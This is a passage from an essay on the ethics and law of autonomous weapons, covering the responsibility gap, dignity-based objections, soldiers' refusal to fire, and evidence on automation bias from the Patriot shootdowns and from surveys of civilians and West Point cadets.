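Attackers must also choose the means that endanger civilians least, if they can do so without giving up any military advantage. Schmitt concludes that an autonomous weapon is unlawful where a human-controlled one would achieve the same objective with less civilian harm and no significant risk to its operator. The same reasoning can favour autonomy. If the autonomous weapon is more accurate, a ban would leave commanders with the one that kills more civilians. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, adds that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may act wrongly. This argument depends on evidence that the AI reduces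 harm, and for most systems little of that evidence is public.

An attacker must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. With an autonomous weapon, it may not become apparent to anyone. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a stretch of road that is empty of civilians, and there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that a civilian vehicle will arrive. After one hour, the risk that the commander's information is wrong is 5 per cent. After twelve hours it is

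1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent.

Limiting the search to one hour would therefore be a substantial precaution. A radio link would help while it lasted, and so would software that can call off an attack. American policy in 2012 required autonomous weapons to finish within the time their commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator for instructions. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours after a person last looked at the area.

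### Programmer, commander, machine

If an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully, it may be hard to say who is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. For ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

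Matthias argues that when a machine learns while in use, it can make errors for which nobody can justly be blamed, because nobody had enough control over it. He calls this a responsibility gap. He imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, and later drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer chose a suitable learning method and wrote it correctly, but the rover acted on experience it gained after landing. His argument applies less directly to a classifier that engineers train, test and then leave unchanged, since they can study its errors before anyone uses it, though they can't predict every one.

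In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. If the aircraft learns and makes its own choices, Sparrow thinks blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

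Armies usually prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander, who did not control those choices.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and whose suffering would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Losing it in battle would matter as much as losing a soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

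Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed. He thinks an army owes even its enemies someone who can be held responsible for their deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. His argument assumes a machine that forms its own reasons for killing. The drones in Zaporizhzhia, which apparently matched camera images to a list of objects, were much more like artillery shells, so by Sparrow's reasoning the people who sent them are responsible.

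### How much of the gap can the law close?

Schmitt denies that there is a gap in responsibility. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is an operator who releases a weapon that can't recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is also guilty if they knew or should have known of such crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them.

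These rules work well for reckless use but poorly for malfunctions. Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates, and software cannot commit a crime. For most war crimes, prosecutors must also prove intent or knowledge. If a well-tested drone unexpectedly attacks a wedding, there may be no one to prosecute. Mistakes by human crews can also go unprosecuted. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban position. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because investigators found that the crew had not known it was a hospital.

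Negligence is a lower standard, since it requires only that someone failed to take reasonable care. An army can discipline an officer who used a drone outside the conditions in which engineers had tested it, and a court could in principle find a manufacturer liable for careless testing. But in the United States, military contractors have a strong defence if they built the equipment to government-approved specifications and warned the government of the dangers they knew about.

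Others would assign responsibility through the military hierarchy. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among several people. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give the victims' families someone to blame, and it answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person volunteered. But the promise would mean little unless it exposed that person to dismissal or prosecution, and a general might volunteer more readily if neither seemed likely.

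A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. This rule covers a malfunctioning drone much more easily than criminal law does, but it is less useful when the victims have no court that can hear their claim. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, but it never accepted legal responsibility. Paying compensation also doesn't satisfy the demand that somebody explain the decision.

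### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich questions the assumption that commanders lack control. He considers a commander who orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone then bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The commander could not control whether the drone bombed those particular soldiers, but did control whether anyone in the region risked being bombed, since the drone would not have been there without the order.

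Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will randomly kill one of two captives. The killer has no control over which of them dies but is still obviously responsible. Because the commander, unlike the killer, may have had good intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which a ranger dies. The leader may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich distinguishes this duty to answer from blame, which depends on whether the commander was careless about the risk.

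His argument becomes more persuasive as the number of missions grows. If each patrol has a 1 per cent chance of an unlawful killing, a commander who orders one can reasonably hope to avoid it. For a hundred independent patrols, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Whoever orders all hundred should expect an unlawful killing, even without knowing who will die or when.

Himmelreich's argument is weaker if the commander misunderstood the risk. If an officer was assured that a program worked, but it was as overconfident as the one in the Air Force's 2021 trial, relying on it in combat would be much riskier than the officer knew. The people who tested and approved the program would then be more to blame than the officer. The argument shows that an autonomous weapon need not leave a gap in responsibility, but to assign blame fairly, investigators must still find out who knew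 how often the weapon failed.

### When an officer has signed

In 2007, Sparrow doubted that having a person approve each strike recommended by a decision-support system settles who answers for errors. He described a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and shows every aircraft as an icon marked friend or foe. If the icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

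In law, the officer who approves a strike, not the software, has made the decision to kill. But control requires knowing the relevant facts, and an officer may not be able to find out why the software nominated a building. Relying on the software can still be reasonable, as it is with a radar that has worked for years. An officer is more to blame if they ignored known failures, or if they had the time and authority to check a target but approved it without checking. If superiors allowed no time for checking, much of the blame belongs to them.

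The strike on the school in Minab seems to have left no responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow described, because people set the pace, set aside warnings and failed to correct a record. But responsibility is still hard to assign, because many people each did a small part. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and it affects large organisations with or without AI. Software involves more people, including the engineers who trained the model and the staff who chose its cut-off score. It can also make a scapegoat of the last person in the process, whom the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

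Armies could assign blame much more easily if they kept better records. For each strike, the system could store what the officer saw, how long they looked at it, which warnings they overrode and who had set the cut-off. The test results would show which errors the army already knew about. Similar records for an autonomous weapon would include the area and time limits its commander chose. Investigators could then tell an officer who ignored a warning from one whose screen never showed it.

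## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if it is accurate?

An army could keep complete records and identify every target correctly, and still face the objection that it should not have let a machine choose whom to kill. Better sensors therefore don't answer the objection. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a general version of it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

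### Tasks that demand wisdom

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could hold a typed conversation. He was shocked when people began confiding in it, according to The Tech's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008). He later distinguished deciding, a kind of calculation that a programmer can automate, from choosing, which takes judgement. Judgement draws on emotions and other things that nobody can calculate, as Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains.

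Weizenbaum granted that a computer could make legal or psychiatric decisions, and that some of them might be correct. He objected that it would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", in a passage quoted by Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks demand wisdom.
2. Nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
3. Nobody should give a task that demands wisdom to something that lacks it, even if it would get the right answer.
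4. So people should not give such tasks to computers.

Weizenbaum's argument applies to weapons only if choosing whom to kill in war demands wisdom. This is plausible for a decision to bomb a house in a village, but less so for returning fire at a uniformed soldier in a trench. His premise that nobody could make computers wise was also easier to defend in 1976 than it is today, and he limited it to "now".

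The third premise is the weakest, because it rules out correct answers with no explanation of who is worse off for receiving them. Weizenbaum's legal example makes it look stronger than it is. A defendant can demand to know why a court found him guilty, and a verdict reached by coin toss would wrong him even if he had committed the crime. An enemy soldier gets no hearing, whether the attacker is a human or a machine. The premise therefore needs a separate reason why the soldier is owed a decision by someone wise.

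Weizenbaum also described scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam, according to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed laying landmines instead. The story is a good warning against replacing a moral question with a technical one, but it doesn't show that a machine must never choose a target.

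### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to say more precisely what machines lack. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out their first argument, that machines can't exercise moral judgement because nobody can write that judgement down as rules. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases.

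Suppose an army programs a robot never to shoot anyone helping a wounded person. An enemy fighter then drags his wounded comrade to a machine gun so that the comrade can keep firing. The programmers add an exception for people heading towards a weapon. The next fighter heads towards a machine gun only because it lies between him and a ditch where he can shelter. A human soldier might handle all these cases well without a rule for any of them.

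This argument largely doesn't apply to systems that learn from examples. A system that learned from thousands of human moral judgements wouldn't need a written definition of a wrongful killing. Philosophical Disquisitions made this reply in 2015, and the reply has become stronger since. A language model can now discuss the man dragging his comrade quite sensibly, although no programmer gave it a rule about him.

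A trained model consists of numbers and arithmetic, so if one ever judged as well as a good person, moral judgement would be codifiable, though in a code that nobody can read. McDowell's argument concerns rules that people could state, so it does not show that such a model is impossible. It does suggest that a model is likely to fail on the cases that defeat every stated rule, because they tend to be unusual and few of them appear in its training data. But this is a worry about accuracy, and if the machine got every case right, it would matter much less that nobody could write out how.

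### Acting for the right reasons

In their second argument, Purves and his colleagues grant that the machine might do the right thing every time, but object that it could not do so for the right reasons, because it has no beliefs or attitudes and so can't treat anything as a reason. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but doesn't care that they are lawful, and to a racist soldier who obeys the law of war but fights because he wants to kill members of a particular group. Most people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if their conduct was faultless. Just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when and how war can be right, also traditionally requires a right intention.

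The comparison with the racist is weaker than it looks. He is alarming partly because he would probably break the rules once nobody was watching, and it is hard to dismiss that suspicion just because the example says he won't. He also has a bad reason for killing, whereas the machine has no reason. A rifle has no reason either, and people judge a shooting by the shooter's reasons.

The international lawyer Heller (2023) develops this reply most fully in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people have chosen and decide nothing themselves, so the reasons that count are those people's. One of his examples is the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s. A helicopter crew can fire it after a sonar contact, and it then seeks out any submarine within range. The crew have not chosen a particular submarine,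 but hardly anyone thinks this makes the torpedo immoral.

Heller's reply fits the torpedo better than it would fit a machine that had learned to make moral distinctions. If someone defends such a machine on the grounds that it can judge cases nobody wrote rules for, they can't easily also say that it merely carries out its programmers' decisions. People would still have chosen to train and send it, but their reasons would explain less about why it killed one person and spared another, and those are also the choices for which the responsibility gap is supposed to arise. Heller seems right about a drone that matches camera images to a list of objects.

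The argument that machines don't act for reasons might also count against driverless cars, which have no reasons for swerving one way instead of the other. Most people would presumably still want the car that kills fewer pedestrians. A weapon is different because it is meant to kill, but that can't explain why the lack of reasons matters so much more in a weapon than in a car.

### Dignity, artillery and mines

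Other critics focus on the person killed, who they say has a claim not to die through a process that can't understand what a life is. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought that a machine could not treat the use of force against someone with the seriousness it deserves, even if it was more accurate than a human. He wanted a person to make a new decision each time, because leaving the choice to a machine may treat the victim as an object. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that the killing is legitimate.

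Artillery shells and bombs dropped from 25,000 feet can't grasp it either. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives another example in an interview by Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a radar-seeking missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker and, with nobody supervising it, destroys the radar it finds, which could be on the roof of a school.

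Heyns could reply that the pilot, unlike the missile, understands what a life is. But so does the commander who activates an autonomous weapon, and Heller sees no reason to think the pilot's awareness is more immediate. He adds that soldiers in a firefight rarely think about the value of the life they are taking, because most are trying to survive. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had made the argument about right reasons, acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

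A critic could accept the comparison and say that artillery and mines are undignified ways to kill too. This is consistent, but the objection then applies to most of modern war, not just to autonomous weapons. Most countries have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, but mainly because mines go on killing and maiming civilians for years after a war, rather than because they are undignified. Sparrow, who thinks that some weapons are evil in themselves, points out in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that an army can mark a minefield and fence it off from civilians. If an enemy soldier climbs the fence and dies, it is hard to see how the mine wronged him in a way that a sentry's bullet would not have.

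A machine that searches a crowd may still differ from a mine. It compares people and selects some of them to die because of their characteristics, which is closer to passing sentence. But the objection seems to be to the selection, so it would also apply to an officer who chose names from a list of scores.

Victims may care more about surviving than about who or what is attacking them. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the machine would select 15 fewer wrong targets. Anyone who could be among those 15 has a reason to prefer the machine. Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people fear death by drone more than death at the hands of soldiers, but those drones had human pilots. As Heller notes, someone under a falling bomb usually can't tell whether a person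 or a program sent it.

An autonomous weapon could violate people's dignity even if they would prefer it to a less accurate one, just as torture wrongs a prisoner who prefers it to execution. But respecting people presumably involves some regard for their wish to stay alive, so dignity can also count in favour of the more accurate weapon.

Understanding the value of human life also does little to protect civilians when the information about a target is wrong. The people who prepared the target list for Minab surely understood what a child's life was worth, but their records listed the school as a military site.

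### Sparing an enemy

Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill. At Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away instead. The philosopher Michael Walzer treats this as a good example of compassion in war. A machine that attacked every German soldier it detected would have identified this one correctly and killed him. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks armies should keep a human at the point of firing to protect the freedom not to pull the trigger.

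Heller is less impressed. The soldiers' sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. The man could also have gone on to execute prisoners, but he could equally have deserted the following week, so this guess is a weak argument. Heller's better point is that mercy doesn't help civilians whom soldiers mistake for fighters. By one estimate he cites, misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

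He also thinks that soldiers who murder civilians almost certainly outnumber those who hold back out of compassion. This may be true, but the evidence is lopsided because monitors count massacres and hardly anyone records the times a soldier chose not to shoot.

Armies could program some leniency into their weapons, for example by making them ignore unarmed soldiers far from any fighting. This would be a policy instead of an act of mercy, but the man enjoying the weather would still survive. The loss is greater when the reason for mercy is something nobody anticipated. How much greater depends on how well a machine can recognise such cases, so part of the argument is again about accuracy.

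### Armies that refuse to shoot

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a stronger argument against these weapons than their capacity for mercy, because it limits what a government can do with its army. Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, recalls the 2011 uprising in Cairo's Tahrir Square, when the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, lost power after the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters. Roth argues that killer robots would not have refused, and that Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had been able to use them. Accuracy makes this problem worse, because an accurate weapon would more reliably hit the people the government wanted to kill.

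Refusal works partly because repression takes so many people. Suppose a massacre needs the cooperation of 50 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent.

If three technicians can launch the machines instead, it is

0.95³ ≈ 86 per cent.

These figures are only an illustration, because real officers influence one another, but a government that needs fewer people to cooperate has less reason to fear that some will refuse. Remotely piloted drones have some of the same effect if a small, loyal team can operate them.

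Heller answers that engineers could build a weapon to refuse any order to attack people it identifies as civilians. He cites Arkin's proposal that changing the weapon's basic legal rules should require two people's permission. Such a weapon could refuse unlawful orders more dependably than soldiers, who often carry them out. But this safeguard protects protesters only if at least one of the two people is independent of the government. A president who controls both can change the rules or buy weapons without them.

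Tahrir Square is also less clear than Roth suggests. Generals made the army's decision to hold fire, and they had their own position to protect. Robots under their control would have held fire too. Two years later, Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in a single day. In Beijing in 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the army replaced him and went ahead. Human refusal often fails, but it has sometimes stopped a massacre, and obedient machines would remove that chance.

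The absence of anger doesn't make up for this, since people organising a massacre may prefer killers who feel neither rage nor pity. Renic and Schwarz observe in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that systematic killing has accompanied some of the worst episodes in history, yet people increasingly present it as a desirable feature of military AI.

Soldiers may also need practice making decisions to be able to refuse bad orders. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, follow Aristotle in treating virtue as a habit, and they worry that soldiers who only watch machines decide will lose the ability to recognise a bad order. They compare this to navigating by the stars, which the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn, then brought back partly so that officers could tell when satellite navigation was wrong. The worry is reasonable, but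 nobody seems to have measured the loss of moral skill, and exercises might prevent some of it. Practice also doesn't guarantee good conduct. French and Lindsay discuss Haditha, in Iraq, where American marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005.

### What a Ranger's mistake shows

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue for keeping lethal decisions in human hands. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. When his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told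 his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude. He also thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Khowst. But he believes close ground combat requires a kind of judgement that AI can't replace: "AI computes; it does not judge." His example is a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

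His story shows the weakness of human judgement more than it supports his conclusion. Ramos was mistaken about who was there, but his values were not at fault, since he never wanted to shoot his own men. The people advising him were tired and under attack, and each new report seemed to confirm the last. A machine given the same reports might have fired too. But a reliable record of every Ranger's position could have prevented the mistake, and keeping one requires no moral judgement.

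Ramos's readiness to take responsibility is admirable, and no machine could do the same. But he took it after the shots, when it could no longer protect the two men, and a commander can also take responsibility for a machine. The example of the child supports him better, but it depends on soldiers being better than machines at telling a child who is playing from one who is planting a bomb. If tests showed the reverse, the example would favour the machine. One mistake can't show how often soldiers or machines get it wrong, but the arrangement Ramos describes, in which software looks for contradictions and a person decides, seems better suited to what happened in Khowst than a person or a machine alone.

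### Ten thousand deaths or one thousand

The sides disagree most clearly over whether it would still be wrong to use a machine that killed fewer civilians. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede, in a passage that Heller quotes, that if autonomous weapons could be expected to reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this might well override the fact that the machines would not act for the right reasons. Leveringhaus, by contrast, says that one could oppose even a technologically perfect killer robot, and the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors hold that no improvement in performance could override the objection from dignity.

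Heller thinks nobody can rebut the absolute view, because people simply accept or reject its premises. But in this example, following it would mean that 9,000 more civilians die so that humans can choose the targets. That seems far too many, especially since those civilians have dignity too.

If benefits can outweigh the objection, the dispute is about how large they must be. Someone could reject a machine that cut deaths from 1,000 to 990 and accept one that cut them to 100. Heller's view leaves little room for requiring a large benefit, because he thinks the law already requires a state to use an autonomous weapon if it would harm fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Even Heyns allowed that there might be an obligation to use machines that complied with the law of war better than people do.

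The total also doesn't show who dies. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend killer robots without relying on adding up lives, and ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Suppose human troops would kill 100 civilians spread across a region, while a machine would kill 60, nearly all of them farmers whose tools look like rifles. The machine would save 40 lives, but the farmers could fairly complain that it made other people safer by putting them at greater risk. An army would have to reduce the risk to the farmers before it could claim that the lower total was enough to justify using the machine.

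A fair comparison must also include people who use the same software. If a person and an accurate machine must both approve a target, they could attack fewer wrong targets than either would alone, provided they make different mistakes. They would also miss more legitimate ones. Showing that the machine is more accurate than unaided soldiers is therefore not enough to justify letting it act alone, unless there is no time or radio link for a person to take part.

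Fewer deaths per strike may not mean fewer deaths in a war. If 500 strikes kill an average of two civilians each, 1,000 people die. If a more accurate weapon halves that average but its owner carries out 3,000 strikes, 3,000 people die. Governments may also start more wars if they can risk machines instead of soldiers. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and thinks critics understate it, because the prospect of fewer civilian deaths would also make war easier to start. Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs) that people should ask less about how to make such weapons comply with the law and more about whether current choices are leading to a more violent future. Heller points out that most weapons developed over the past century have made war easier in the same way, so the objection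 isn't specific to autonomous weapons, but a government still has to consider it when deciding whether to adopt them.

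## Does human approval keep the decision in human hands?

Armed forces often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will approve every attack. Approval helps only if that person is more likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly by testing pilots and students. The US Army got some evidence of its own in 2003, when its Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft.

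### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, an error of omission. French and Lindsay describe a 1999 experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had volunteers watch the instruments in a flight simulator. Volunteers with an automated aid noticed only 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while those without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. The researchers had told the volunteers with the aid that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were completely reliable.

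In a small 1992 NASA study, a checklist suggested shutting down one engine, although the gauges showed worse damage to another. Three-quarters of the crews who got the checklist from a computer followed the suggestion, compared with a quarter of those who had it on paper. Recordings showed that the crews with the computer discussed much less information before they decided.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement, and it can do just as much harm. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90 of 100 vehicles as military or civilian. An officer who accepts every answer makes 10 mistakes. An officer who distrusts the system and overrules 20 of its answers at random corrects about 2 mistakes but adds about 18, for a total of about 26. Telling officers to be more sceptical is therefore not enough, because they also need to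 know when to be sceptical.

It can be hard to tell whether people trusted a system too much or too little. French and Lindsay blame the USS Vincennes disaster on automation bias, saying the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same disaster as an example of people rejecting a correct output. The official investigation doesn't fully support either account. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, which the crew missed, but the crew themselves decided it was a fighter after a misleading identification signal.

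### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. The battery's radar display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The soldiers checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and found none, most likely because of a power failure that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their rules allowed them to.

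The identification was much less certain than the symbol made it look. Engineers had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so its criteria were broad enough that a descending jet could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as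 its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on whether the soldiers approved the strike or failed to stop it. The Ministry of Defence says they launched the missile. French and Lindsay, following the writer Peter Singer, say the soldiers had a veto over the system and were unwilling to use it. In both accounts, the crew saw the same symbol, had the same minute to decide and had the same training.

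The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. By then, commanders had ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 while searching for the missile.

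The officer at headquarters had not meant to approve an attack. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that recommendation unfair.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded air, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Hawley had warned about over-reliance on it in an unpublished 1992 paper. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley writes that the legal requirement for "positive human control" had little effect, because officials considered it met if someone was sitting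 at the console.

After a Patriot unit shot down an F-18, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the war, since ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles after that.

Some researchers put more of the blame on the people who design and buy such systems. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in software development and procurement contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes disaster and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. This fits the Tornado case well, because the people who wrote the broad criteria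 had settled much of the decision before the crew was involved.

Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines the Patriot cases and three airliners that air defences shot down, including Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The crews used quite different equipment, so automation can't be the whole explanation. Crews short of time and context seem prone to this kind of mistake whatever system they use.

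### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Accidents show how approval can fail but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those from China and Russia included only city dwellers.

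Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden. After each answer, participants outside the control condition received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

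People changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI, rising from 20 per cent for those with the least background to 25 per cent for those with some, then falling to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. The fall is less certain than the rise, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran to 0.86.

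Describing the AI as well tested increased switching by only about 2 percentage points, and the harder pictures increased it by 3 or 4 points. People who got every practice answer wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

These figures measure switching, which is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The 23 per cent figure also understates how often they deferred, because the advice was randomly right half the time and so contradicted only about half of their first answers. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

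A separate analysis of accuracy found that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice better, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that knowledge helps people judge when to trust advice, which matters more than how often they switch.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

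| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 8% | 18% |

The last row covers only the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. It adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

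The real gap between cadets and civilians may be larger. People whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice, so it could not mislead them. If accuracy on the easier pictures was about the same as in practice, wrong advice misled about 11 per cent of the cadets who first answered correctly (8.3 / 0.77) and 35 per cent of the civilians who did (18.2 / 0.52).

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. That figure is hard to believe, because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so both groups would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of all correct advice. The count probably includes people who had agreed with the advice from the start. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that cadets resist bad advice better, but it provides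 little evidence of how often they reject good advice.

It also doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task, knew more about AI, and took the survey three years after the civilians, when many more people had used chatbots. West Point may also attract people who are harder to sway. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause and suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and older officers.

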